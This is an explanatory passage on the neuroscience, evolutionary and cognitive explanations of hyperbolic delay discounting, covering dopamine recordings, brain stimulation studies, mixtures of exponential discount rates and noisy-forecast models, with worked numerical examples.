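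It is also the best evidence from human brains for explicit discounting. A signal that tracked only delay would decline in the same way in patient and impatient people. In this experiment, the signal declined more steeply in people who chose more impatiently. The experiment had ten participants, which is enough to show that such a match can occur but not how common it is.

However, the match was with the value of the whole offer, not with the discount factor. Finding the discount factor would require a signal that depends on the delay and the person's k but not on the amount. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* argues that the brain represents the discount factor separately from the utility of the reward, but also reports that researchers disagree about what each region contributes.

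### Dopamine and delays of a few seconds

Recordings from single neurons measure brain activity more directly than blood oxygen does. In an experiment Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz published in 2008, monkeys chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Schultz's review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* gives the results. Compared with a reward after 2 seconds, the same reward lost about 25 percent of its value to the monkeys at 4 seconds, 50 percent at 8 and 75 percent at 16. Dopamine neurons also responded more weakly to cues that predicted a reward as the delay increased from 2 to 16 seconds, although the amount of the reward stayed the same.

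A hyperbola fitted the monkeys' choices, but the rounded figures alone would hardly be enough to establish that shape. A hyperbola with k = 0.25 per second predicts losses of 25, 50 and 70 percent, while an exponential that matches the loss at 8 seconds predicts 21, 50 and 80 percent. The similarity between the neurons and the choices is therefore better evidence that both are sensitive to delay than that both follow one particular formula. Individual dopamine neurons can also discount at different rates, which an average can hide. A learning rule called HDTD can build up a hyperbolic decline step by step.

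Dopamine neurons respond to the cue before the reward arrives, so their activity could influence a choice. But a correlation cannot show that the monkeys used the signal to choose. The response might instead help them learn, or make them act more vigorously when a reward is close.

Monkeys waiting seconds for a reward are also in a very different situation from people deciding about money months away. Lukinova and colleagues partly addressed this difference with their sound task, which used delays of seconds. The share of later choices in that task correlated at only 0.30 with the share in the written task with delays of days. Once the researchers controlled for the written task with short waits, impatience in the sound task no longer helped predict impatience over days.

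Even when the wait lasts seconds, the delay that affects the brain may not be the delay to the money. Ainslie describes an experiment by Wittmann and colleagues in which people chose between sums of 1 to 24 cents with delays of 2 to 64 seconds. They discounted the sums hyperbolically, although all the money came at the end of the experiment. In a similar study by Gregorios-Pippas and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum declined with delay in about half the participants and showed no discounting in the rest. Ainslie infers that people valued the announcement of a win for its own sake, like points in a video game. If so, a researcher who puts the announced delay into the formula for the value of money is not measuring how people discount money.

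### Why a value signal can appear without a discount weight

A signal could match discounted value perfectly and still not reveal how the brain produced it. The earlier rule of ranking rewards by A/(c + t), which leads to the same choices as hyperbolic discounting, shows why. With k = 0.2 per day, the fixed time c is five days, and the two calculations give these results:

| Offer | Amount times discount weight | Amount per day, including the fixed five days |
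|---|---|---|
| $37.50 today | $37.50 × 1 = $37.50 | $37.50/5 = $7.50 |
| $60 in 3 days | $60 × 0.625 = $37.50 | $60/8 = $7.50 |
| $75 in 5 days | $75 × 0.5 = $37.50 | $75/10 = $7.50 |
| $60 in 15 days | $60 × 0.25 = $15.00 | $60/20 = $3.00 |

The first column of results is always five times the second, so any brain signal that correlates with one correlates equally well with the other. A larger sample or better scanner would not change that. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* derives an apparent hyperbolic discount function from the goal of maximising reward per unit of time. Glimcher and colleagues' results therefore support a value signal but don't show that the brain uses a discount weight to compute it.

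Some neuroscientists doubt that the signal represents value. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that the brain may make many choices without putting the options on a common scale. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. Valuable options also attract attention and prompt more vigorous action, so brain regions that respond to attention or vigor will seem to encode value.

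They use honeybees to illustrate the problem. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites that differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks three or four of these, not very accurately, then signals an estimate of the site's quality to the other bees. Scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with the value of the site, although no bee had calculated that value.

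Some recordings look more like the result of a comparison than like the values being compared. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A neuron that encodes a reward's present value should respond the same way whatever the alternative. The neurons may instead be adjusting to the range of rewards on offer, because their firing rates are limited, and other studies have found more stable responses. But Hayden and Niv think a code for relative preference is the simpler explanation.

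Human brain scans raise a similar difficulty. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, both when people chose between rewards at different dates and when they chose between gambles. A region that responds the same way to risk and delay may help people choose, but it is an unlikely place to find a quantity specific to delay.

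As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv propose checking whether the signal adds up as value should. If two cues each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, neurons that encode value should respond to the new combination as they do to a single cue for 0.2 millilitres. To their knowledge, no one had run this test. A similar test for discounting would check that the signal is the same for new offers of equal present value, such as the first three in the table. Passing it would answer much of Hayden and Niv's criticism, but the discount weight and the amount per day would still predict the same result.

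Their other objection is that a formula which multiplies an amount by a weight may be far from the basic steps of human thought. To apply it, a person has to combine the amount and delay of one option before comparing that option with another. But when experimenters let people choose which information to look at, people tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving on to the next. This makes the calculation look less natural than its simple formula suggests, though it does not rule out a discount weight, because people could gather the information in one order and combine it in another.

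### Discounting from the soonest reward

Glimcher and colleagues' second experiment raised a different problem. New participants made the same choices as before, mixed with others in which the sooner reward was 60 days away. A hyperbola measured from the present predicts more patience in the second set. Instead, the same hyperbola fitted both sets of each person's choices if the researchers measured delays in the second set from day 60. People seemed to want money as soon as possible, whether that meant now or in two months. Kable and Glimcher developed this finding in a 2010 paper.

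Suppose someone has a k of 0.01 per day, and so values $20 today as much as $26 in 30 days. If both dates move 60 days later, ordinary hyperbolic discounting predicts that the person will need only $23.75 to wait the extra 30 days. Under the as-soon-as-possible rule, it still takes $26. The discount curve is still hyperbolic under this rule, but postponing both rewards equally doesn't change the person's choice, as under exponential discounting.

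Read's experiments on subadditivity had found the same combination, but it does not fit Keren and Roelofsma's, whose participants became much more patient when both rewards were further away. Where the combination holds, the brain cannot be applying a fixed D(t), because the weight on a reward depends on what else is available. A reward 90 days away has a weight of 0.53 when the alternative is immediate and 0.77 when the alternative is 60 days away.

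Applied consistently, the rule can lead to circular choices. With k = 0.01, the person prefers $20 today to $25.50 in 30 days, and $25.50 in 30 days to $32.50 in 60 days, but also prefers $32.50 in 60 days to $20 today. The experiment did not test for this. If people do choose this way, no single set of present values could describe their preferences, so it would be a mistake to look for those values in the brain.

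The scans also showed much lower activity in the striatum and cingulate cortex when both rewards were at least 60 days away, even though people traded amount against delay exactly as before. A simple value signal would not predict this. The overall level of activity therefore depended on how far away the rewards were, but it did not make people more or less patient.

Glimcher and colleagues suggest that a later stage of processing divides the signal for each option by a weighted sum of the signals for all of them. In a simplified version, signals of 20 and 24 become 0.45 and 0.55. If postponing both rewards by two months halves the signals to 10 and 12, the results are still 0.45 and 0.55, so the choice does not change. Their model contains an explicit discount weight, but it is exponential. Dividing these exponentially discounted signals explains why postponing both rewards makes no difference,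 but it does not by itself explain the hyperbolic curve, because two options with equal exponential values would still be equal after the division.

### Interfering with the calculation

Stronger evidence would come from changing the signal and seeing whether choices change with it. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) used repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), which delivers magnetic pulses through the scalp, to briefly disrupt activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made people choose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often. The stimulation did not change choices between two delayed rewards or people's judgements of how attractive immediate and delayed rewards were.

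If the left prefrontal cortex held the discount weight, disrupting it should have changed those judgements too. Doubling k from 0.2 to 0.4 per day, for example, would cut the present value of $60 in 33 days from $7.89 to $4.23. The unchanged choices between delayed rewards are weaker evidence, because some of them don't depend on k. A hyperbolic discounter choosing between $50 in 30 days and $60 in 33 days takes the $60 however large k is. Figner and colleagues concluded that the region helps people resist an immediate reward, not that it computes the value of a delayed one.

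*Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* disputes part of that conclusion. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people chose a larger future payment over a smaller one that day, even after the researchers controlled for the value of the payments. Its connection to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex at the moment of choice suggested that it influences the valuation itself. This influence may be absent when people judge a reward on its own, which would explain why Figner and colleagues found no change in people's judgements. On this account, the stimulation did alter a value, but it may have done so by weakening self-control, without changing any weight for delay.

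Another rTMS experiment suggests that a fitted discount rate can depend on self-control in this way. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* started from the idea that large sums prompt people to exert more control, which would explain the magnitude effect. The researchers disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and found that the effect depends on that region. A weight that depended only on delay would be the same for large and small sums, so at least part of what k measures in such choices comes from a process that responds to the amount.

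Researchers have also changed people's patience by stimulating a region further back in the brain. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports that disrupting this region altered the discount functions fitted to people's choices, and its interactions with the striatum affected value signals there. This comes closer to the test for explicit discounting, because the intervention affected both choices and the activity that tracks discounted value. But the researchers think the region helps people focus on outcomes for their future selves. Someone who pictures a future reward less vividly may find it less attractive even if the weight for its delay is unchanged.

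A more recent experiment, *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, used a weak alternating current through the scalp instead of magnetic pulses. The current changed how people mentally projected themselves through time and how they remembered to carry out intentions, but it did not change their delay discounting. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex can affect how people think about the future without changing how much they discount it, though one null result with a different technique does not overturn the earlier experiments.

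## Averaging over many constant discount rates

A brain could produce a hyperbolic curve without computing one, because an average of exponential curves with different rates is not exponential. The average falls quickly at first because the steep curves do. At long delays, the steep curves are already near zero, so the average falls at the rate of the shallow ones.

### How exponentials add up to a hyperbola

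Exponential discounting can be written as e^(−λt), where λ is the constant rate of loss. This is the same function as γ^t, with λ = −ln γ. Suppose a chooser gives equal weight to a slow curve with λ = 0.02 per day and a fast one with λ = 0.5 per day.

| Delay in days | Slow curve | Fast curve | Average | Rate of loss over the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.178 |
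| 3 | 0.942 | 0.223 | 0.582 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.007 | 0.413 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.000 | 0.274 | 0.020 |

The average's rate of loss falls tenfold in ten days, although each of the two curves has a constant rate. This fall is enough to produce the choices in the earlier example. The chooser takes $50 today over $60 in three days because the $60 has a present value of only $34.95. When both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, the chooser takes the $60 because its present value is $15.51 and that of the $50 is $13.72.

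Two rates do not make a true hyperbola, because the average can never fall more slowly than its slowest component. Here the rate of loss levels off at 0.02 per day, while a hyperbola's keeps falling towards zero. Matching the hyperbola at every delay therefore takes a continuous spread of rates that reaches down to zero. The right spread is an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. Its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Multiplying each curve by the density of its rate and adding them all up gives

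D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ

= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

= (1/k) / (1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt).

The result is exact, so rates with a mean of 0.2 per day reproduce the hyperbola in the earlier examples. Other distributions of rates give other curves. The gamma distribution, a more flexible family that includes the exponential, gives the function (1 + at)^(−b/a) that Laibson used.

The derivation doesn't specify what the rates represent. They could be possible values of some danger the chooser is unsure about, each weighted by its probability. They could also be the discount rates of many separate learners inside one brain. Both accounts predict the same result for every choice between single rewards that a person makes today, but they predict different behavior from that person next month.

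### An unknown chance of losing the reward

The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou proposed the account based on danger in 1998, starting from the idea that a promised reward may never arrive. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that someone with a 60 percent chance of receiving a reward should value the offer at 60 percent of the reward. The probability that a reward survives until its date can therefore serve as a discount function.

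*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) illustrates this with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens. If the hazard rate is a constant λ and the bird knows it, the berries survive for a time t with probability e^(−λt), and the bird should discount exponentially. If the hazard rate declined over time, the discount rate would too, but Dasgupta and Maskin see no general reason to expect such a decline.

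Sozou assumed that the hazard rate is constant but that the chooser does not know its value. The chooser must then average the survival probability over all the rate's possible values. If the chooser's uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, the average probability of survival to time t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the hazard rate the chooser initially expects.

On this account, $60 in three days is worth $37.50 to someone because they think there is a 37.5 percent chance of never getting it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions leave no role for a dislike of waiting, so someone who fits the account perfectly might be entirely patient and discount delayed rewards only because they doubt they will get them.

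### What happens while the person waits

The longer the reward survives, the more likely it is that the hazard rate is low, because at a high rate the reward would probably have been lost by now. After a time t without a loss, Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each λ by e^(−λt), which makes it proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + t)). The distribution is still exponential, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt).

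With k = 0.2 per day, the expected hazard after thirty safe days is 0.2/7, or about 0.029 per day. Someone who discounts only because of the hazard will then discount far less for a further three-day wait than at the start. The table compares this person with one whose k stays at 0.2.

| Chooser | $50 in 30 days against $60 in 33 days | The same rewards on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the safe wait | $7.14 against $7.89 | $50.00 against $55.26 |
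| Keeps k at 0.2 per day | $7.14 against $7.89 | $50.00 against $37.50 |

The person who learns never switches. Choosing the $60 was always a bet that the reward, having lasted thirty days, would last another three. The probability of that is 7/7.6, or 92 percent, both when the person makes the plan and when the thirty days are up.

In Sozou's example of apparent inconsistency, someone prefers a bottle of wine in three months to a cake in two, but prefers a cake now to wine in one month. The probabilities that a reward survives to zero, one, two and three months are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the wine is worth one and a half cakes, both choices maximise expected reward. The person makes both choices today. If two months pass without a loss, the probability that the wine survives one more month is 3/4, up from 1/2 today, so the wine is worth 1.125 cakes in expectation and the person still prefers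 it. Sozou's argument therefore justifies the answers people give in front-end delay tests, but does not imply that they will go back on a plan.

Dasgupta and Maskin draw the same distinction and also say that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal. As the date approaches and the hazard looks smaller, the person should become more determined to wait. In the example above, the advantage of waiting does grow, from $0.75 to $5.26. But the ratio between the two values stays the same, so a person who originally preferred the smaller reward would not switch to the larger one either.

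This assumes that the same hazard threatens both rewards and that the person has been exposed to it for a while. A new promise from a stranger carries a new hazard, and the person may learn little about it from past safe waits. A person could therefore discount every new offer steeply for years without ever abandoning an old one.

This pattern resembles the front-end effect that Read and colleagues found with payments, which came without an overall shift towards the sooner sum. So the account can explain a result that a fixed hyperbola cannot. It explains the steepness of discounting less well. The one-month answer in Thaler's survey implied a k of about 4 per year. If distrust alone explained this, a typical respondent would have to think there was an 80 percent chance of never receiving money promised for next year.

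Collins, in *Evolution and irrationality*, raises a more general form of this difficulty, which is that payment is nearly certain in many of the experiments. A defender could reply that people inherited their discounting from ancestors who lived with greater dangers, but Collins thinks this explanation risks being a just-so story. The reply would also give up the account's best prediction, that people won't reverse their choices, because they would reverse them if their inherited curve ignored whether the reward had survived. Guaranteeing a payment could help separate current distrust from an inherited habit.

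### Uncertainty that does produce reversals

To explain why some people really do change their minds, Dasgupta and Maskin made the date of the reward uncertain as well. Suppose the blackbird's raspberries are worth 50 units of food and are due to ripen on day 10, while blackberries on another bush are worth 55 and are due on day 13. The bird can watch only one bush. Crows threaten both at a known, constant rate of 0.05 per day. Judged from the start, each fruit also has a 5 percent chance of ripening early on any given day before it is due.

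At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 36.3 and the raspberries 34.8, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by just before day 10, the raspberries are worth 50 and the blackberries 48.5, so the bird should switch. Part of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance of getting a large meal early. Each day without ripe fruit removes some of that chance, and the loss matters more for the larger meal.

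The bird discounts exponentially throughout and gains by switching. A preference reversal can therefore happen without hyperbolic discounting or any other declining discount rate. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that evolution may have given animals urges suited to such situations. These urges would lead to mistakes only when the timing of a reward is unusual, such as when an experimenter fixes the date.

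### Many learners in one brain

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) applies the same mathematics to learning. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way for a machine, and perhaps a brain, to learn to predict reward. The learner estimates the value of each situation, then adjusts that estimate towards the reward it receives plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. The value of a reward ten steps away passes back one step at a time, shrinking by the same fraction at each step.

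Learning values one step at a time suits exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is harder to produce this way because the fraction lost at each step depends on how far away the reward is, which the learner doesn't record. Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore simulated an agent made of many "micro-agents", each with its own constant discount factor γ and its own value estimates. The whole agent chose according to their combined estimates.

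They drew the values of γ evenly between 0 and 1. The average of γ^t over that range is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbola with k = 1 per time step. This matches the earlier derivation, because an even spread of γ corresponds to an exponential distribution of λ with mean 1. With 200 micro-agents, the hyperbola fitted the agent's discounting almost perfectly, and a few dozen were enough for a close approximation.

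The simulated agent also passed the test Mazur devised for pigeons. The slope relating the two delays equalled the ratio of the two rewards, even though each micro-agent on its own would have given a slope of 1.

When Kurth-Nelson and Redish included more micro-agents that discounted slowly, the agent as a whole became more patient, and adding more fast ones made it less so. Smokers, problem gamblers and people who abuse drugs discount more steeply than others, and on this account they might have a different mixture of micro-agents. Some mixtures don't produce a hyperbola. For example, a brain with many very slow and very fast micro-agents but few in between would give a curve more like the two-rate example. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that large enough data sets could reveal such differences. This has happened in memory research, where psychologists once thought that forgetting followed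 a hyperbola and later found that a sum of exponentials fitted better.

Where the averaging happens also matters. A learner could treat a ten-second delay as one long situation or as ten situations of one second each. With k = 1 per second, a reward at the end of the undivided delay keeps 1/11 of its value. If the learner applies the hyperbola separately to each second, the value halves every second, which is exponential discounting, and only 1/1,024 remains after ten seconds.

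The same thing happens if the micro-agents pool their estimates after every step. The agent discounts hyperbolically over both versions of the delay only when each micro-agent keeps its own estimates until the agent chooses. A brain that worked this way would need to keep many values in parallel for every situation, which is a much stronger claim than that its neurons discount at different rates.

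Kurth-Nelson and Redish considered it an open question whether people discount more over a delay when it is divided into parts. Read's experiments on subadditivity suggest that they do when they judge each part in a separate choice, but people who experience a series of short waits may respond differently.

The learners' account and Sozou's also predict different changes in preference over time. A safe wait gives a person reason to rule out high hazard rates, but it does not remove the fast learners from the brain. On day 30, the mixture is unchanged, so $60 in three days is again worth $37.50 and the person switches to the $50. If such a stable mixture governed choices about money, Read and colleagues should have found a clear shift towards the sooner payment.

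In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues published an early machine learning version of this idea in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Their agent learned values at many discount rates at once and combined them into an approximately hyperbolic value. Learning at several rates could improve an agent's play on Atari games even when the agent chose its moves using a single exponential rate instead of the combined value.

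### A learning rule with the hyperbola built in

William Alexander and Joshua Brown showed in 2010 that one learner can discount hyperbolically step by step after all. Their rule, hyperbolically discounted temporal difference learning (HDTD), uses the value that remains as a clue to the delay. For a single reward R, each step backwards in time changes the value V to

V/(1 + kV/R).

With R = $60 and k = 0.2, three steps take the value from $60 to $50, $42.86 and $37.50, exactly matching the hyperbola. The learner never represents the delay. When V is close to R, the reward must be near, and the rule removes a larger fraction of V than it does when V is much smaller than R.

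The two models give the same value for a single reward but different values for a sequence of rewards. Micro-agents discount each reward independently, so the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards' discounted values. Under HDTD, adding a nearby reward raises the value of the others, so the sequence is worth more than that sum.

In *Discounting of reward sequences*, Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) used this difference to test the models. They asked 25 people, nearly all of them students, to choose between an immediate sum and three later payments of $1,000 each. The first payment came after 3 to 84 months, with 12 or 60 months between payments. In other choices, the alternative to the immediate sum was a single later payment of $1,000 or $3,000. All the money was hypothetical. For each schedule, they used 14 successive choices to narrow down the immediate sum that the person found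 equally attractive.

The researchers then compared seven models. The table gives each model's average score, which rises with worse fit and with more parameters, so lower is better. The parallel model adds up separate hyperbolic values. The researchers used it in place of the micro-agents because it is easier to fit.

| Model | How it values three payments | Average score | People it fitted best |
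|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, with a shape parameter | Discounts each hyperbolically and adds them | 321.9 | 5 |
| Mixed | Adds them up as of the first payment, then discounts the package | 322.4 | 3 |
| Parallel | Discounts each hyperbolically and adds them | 324.6 | 2 |
| Exponential | Discounts each exponentially and adds them | 325.9 | 7 |
| HDTD | Lets each payment raise the value of the others | 327.0 | 3 |
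| HDTD, with a shape parameter | As above | 327.9 | 0 |
| Serial | Discounts from each payment back to the one before | 333.8 | 5 |

The parallel model fitted significantly better than HDTD. The data were noisy, with an average error of $272, so Zarr and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the two models apart by simulating choices from each with the same amount of noise. The method picked the correct model both times. They also cite a study by Kirby in which the parallel model accurately predicted choices about real money.

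This is reasonable evidence against HDTD, at least as a description of how people value a series of payments they read about. It does not favor micro-agents over an explicit hyperbola, because a brain that calculated 1/(1 + kt) for each payment, multiplied the payment by it, and added up the results would also follow the parallel model perfectly. The experiment could not distinguish the parallel model from exponential discounting, which was the best model for more people than any other. The mixed model also scored well, so it remains unclear whether people value each payment independently.

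### Dopamine neurons with different time horizons

Brain recordings can address whether separate exponential learners exist, which the sequence experiment could not. Two papers published together in *Nature* in 2025 reported that they may exist. Harvard MCB's *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales* describes the first, in which Paul Masset and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Each neuron's activity fitted exponential discounting at a fixed rate, and the rates differed between neurons. Some neurons responded mainly to imminent rewards, while others responded to rewards much further off.

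The second paper, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), by Margarida Sousa and colleagues in Lisbon, includes recordings from six mice of 43 neurons that the researchers used light to identify as dopamine neurons. These neurons, too, differed in how steeply they discounted. The two groups worked independently and reached the same main conclusion, so the variety is less likely to be an artefact of one laboratory's methods.

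Other species show similar variety. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats discount future rewards faster in the upper, outer part of the striatum than in the lower part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes two neurons from different parts of the monkey midbrain. One neuron's responses fitted a γ of 0.66, while the other responded only to the value of the immediate reward.

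*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* also provides some evidence, from experiments in which researchers stimulated neurons in the striatum that influence dopamine neurons. The dopamine response matched the formula γV(now) − V(a moment ago), with γ below 1. The clearest sign came from long stimulation, when the response settled below zero, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. This is expected if the circuit multiplies the current value by a number less than 1. If γ were 1, the two terms would cancel under constant input and the response would return to zero.

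None of these experiments shows that the brain averages the neurons' signals to make a choice. The variety of discount rates might help with learning instead. Masset and colleagues found that artificial agents with several discount rates learned complex tasks more efficiently than agents with one, much as Fedus and colleagues had. Masset describes the use of these signals in real decisions as the next question to study.

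A group of neurons with different rates also carries more information than their average. Suppose one neuron discounts at 0.02 per day and another at 0.5, and both respond to $60 in three days. Their signals would be 56.5 and 13.4, a ratio of 4.2. Only a three-day delay gives that ratio, whatever the size of the reward, so later processing could work out both the delay and the amount. Sousa and colleagues used this principle to reconstruct a map of how large the coming rewards might be and when they might arrive, from 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue. The University of Geneva (2025), where part of Masset's team worked, likewise describes the dopamine system as representing each reward separately, together with when the animal expects it.

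A brain with such a map could average the signals and choose hyperbolically, or it could read the delay from the map and apply another rule, so it would not have to use any particular discount function. In addition, the mice were waiting only seconds, and Lukinova and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the same process governs human choices over months.

Subject to those limits, the recordings support the possibility that people discount but have no hyperbolic discount function. Individual dopamine neurons seem to discount, and a hyperbola would appear only when the brain combines their signals. The fitted k would then depend on how those signals are weighted. In the two-rate example, raising the slow curve's weight from one half to three quarters cuts the first day's rate of loss from 0.23 to 0.12, even though neither curve changes.

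## Errors in estimating delays and delayed value

Someone who takes $50 today over $60 in three days may be underestimating how much the $60 will be worth to them, misjudging how long three days is, or making a mistake when combining the amount and the delay. Any of these errors can make their choices fit a hyperbolic curve, even if they are sure the money will arrive and have no hyperbolic discount function.

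### A patient person with a blurred view of the future

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes a perfectly patient person who cannot foresee exactly how much a future reward will be worth to them. The person imagines the reward and forecasts its worth as s, which equals the true worth u plus a random error. The forecasts are right on average but become less reliable as the delay grows. The person also has a general expectation about rewards of that kind, called a prior, with mean μ and variance σ_u².

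The best estimate combines the forecast with the prior and relies more on whichever is more precise. Suppose the variance of the forecasting error is σ_ε²t, so that it grows in proportion to the delay. This would happen if each extra day added an independent error of the same size. When both the error and the prior follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the forecast is then

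(1/σ_ε²t) / (1/σ_ε²t + 1/σ_u²) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α = σ_ε²/σ_u² is the ratio of one day's noise variance to the variance of the prior. The person's estimate is μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt). Since s equals u on average, the average estimate is

μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt).

If the prior mean is zero, this is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbola with α in place of k. With α = 0.2 per day, a reward that will be worth $60 in three days looks, on average, worth $37.50. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting, because the person behaves like a hyperbolic discounter without valuing later rewards any less. They also prove that a researcher who assumed a discount function and fitted it to such choices would recover this hyperbola.

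The estimates depend heavily on the prior mean. The table shows the average estimates of someone with α = 0.2 who expects rewards of this kind to be worth nothing, and of someone who expects them to be worth $40.

| Prior mean | $50 today against $60 in 3 days | $50 in 30 days against $60 in 33 days |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50.00 against $37.50 | $7.14 against $7.89 |
| $40 | $50.00 against $52.50 | $41.43 against $42.63 |

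With the higher prior, the person waits in both cases. Delay can even make a reward look better if its true worth lies between zero and the prior mean. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, the prior mean is 1, α is 0.1, and a reward worth 0.5 that is ten periods away appears, on average, to be worth 0.75.

They argue that the prior mean will often be close to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common and partly because even pleasant events use time and money that could go elsewhere. This is plausible for life in general, but less so for an experiment in which every offer is between $40 and $52. A person who learned from those offers would soon expect something in that range and would then discount much less.

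The hyperbola also depends on how the noise grows. If forecasts of all future rewards were equally noisy, the person would apply the same penalty to them all, like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with γ = 1. Exponential discounting would require the variance of the noise to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. The as-if discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance grows at a steady or slowing pace, so this decline holds more generally than the exact hyperbola.

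They reach a similar curve without any random noise. Suppose the worth of a future event depends on ten features, and imagining each one takes as many mental steps as there are days until the event. Someone who can manage twenty steps can imagine all ten features of an event two days away, five features at four days and two at ten days. The weight their estimate gives to the true worth equals the fraction of features they imagine (1, 0.5 and 0.2), so beyond two days it is inversely proportional to the delay.

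### Changing one's mind without wanting to be bound

A person with noisy forecasts does not always make the same choice. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $50, and α is again 0.2 per day. Gabaix and Laibson's formula then gives a 70 percent chance of taking $50 today over $60 in three days. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, that chance falls to 49 percent. A slight majority of people would therefore plan to wait, but most would take the $50 when it became available.

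Read and colleagues found that people switched about equally often in each direction, which supports only part of this prediction. The model predicts switches in both directions because forecasts change, but it also predicts that more of them will be towards the sooner reward.

The reversals in the model come from new information, so the person should never pay to restrict their later choices. In thirty days they will see the $50 clearly and the $60 much better than now, and a binding choice made today could not use that information. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees the reversal, by contrast, regards the later choice as a mistake and may pay to prevent it.

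Gabaix and Laibson point out that businesses rarely sell commitment for its own sake, with exceptions such as personal trainers and apps that block distracting websites. Experiments have found some demand for commitment, but in most of them the demand was weak and people would pay little or nothing for it. Weak demand is consistent with noisy forecasts, but also with hyperbolic discounting by people who don't foresee that they will change their minds.

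Demand for commitment is more informative than its absence. Members of the Christmas savings clubs that Strotz described accepted poor returns, which a perfectly patient person with blurred foresight would not do to restrain themselves. Other researchers have suggested that some apparent demand may come from confusion about the offer, so a single laboratory choice is weak evidence. A better test is whether people want commitment more as they gain experience. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a 50-year-old who finally realises that the only way to stop playing so much computer chess is to delete the app. If the problem were poor foresight, the person's forecasts would improve with experience, and they would play less without deleting the app. Gabaix and Laibson accept that both kinds of people may exist, since they intend their mechanism to operate alongside present bias and ordinary discounting.

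### Experience, time to think and vivid imagination

If impatience comes from poor forecasts, anything that improves the forecasts should reduce it. Gabaix and Laibson collect findings that fit this prediction. People who score higher on intelligence tests discount less, and so do older people, unless their mental abilities are declining. People discount more when they have to keep other information in mind while choosing. Discount rates measured in different areas of life correlate only weakly, as one would expect if people foresee some things better than others. Monkeys choose more patiently when the task resembles foraging.

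Much of this evidence is indirect. Intelligent people might be better at forecasting, but they might also be better at arithmetic, richer or more trusting of the experimenter. Experiments that change how well people can think about the future are more useful. In one by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people divided a tedious task between that day and a later date, and some had to wait an hour before deciding. The wait made them more patient and lowered measured discounting by 16 percentage points. It had little effect on their decisions about other things.

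This result also applies to unpleasant tasks, which are negative rewards. A noisy forecast shrinks these towards zero too, so a future task looks less unpleasant than it will be. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the effect with a driver who sees a distant pothole. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4 units, and swerving now would mean a loss of 2. The driver knows that most potholes are small and cannot see this one well, so on average the driver estimates the loss from hitting it at only 1.3 and does not swerve. Someone who puts off writing a report may have underestimated the effort in the same way.

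Better information about later consequences can change important decisions. When Liebman and Luttmer taught older American workers how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, the share still working a year afterwards rose by four percentage points. These workers may have known what they wanted but not how the rules worked. In other studies, training people to visualise the future increased their investment in preventive health care and helped entrepreneurs.

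In a 2010 laboratory study, Peters and Büchel found that people valued delayed rewards more highly when experimenters prompted them to picture events at the time of the reward. This fits Gabaix and Laibson's account if picturing the events makes people's forecasts of the reward's value more accurate. But thinking of a pleasant event could also raise the forecast without making it more accurate, for instance by making the person feel good about that date. A stricter test would use rewards that are worth less than people expect, because picturing those more clearly should make people less willing to wait.

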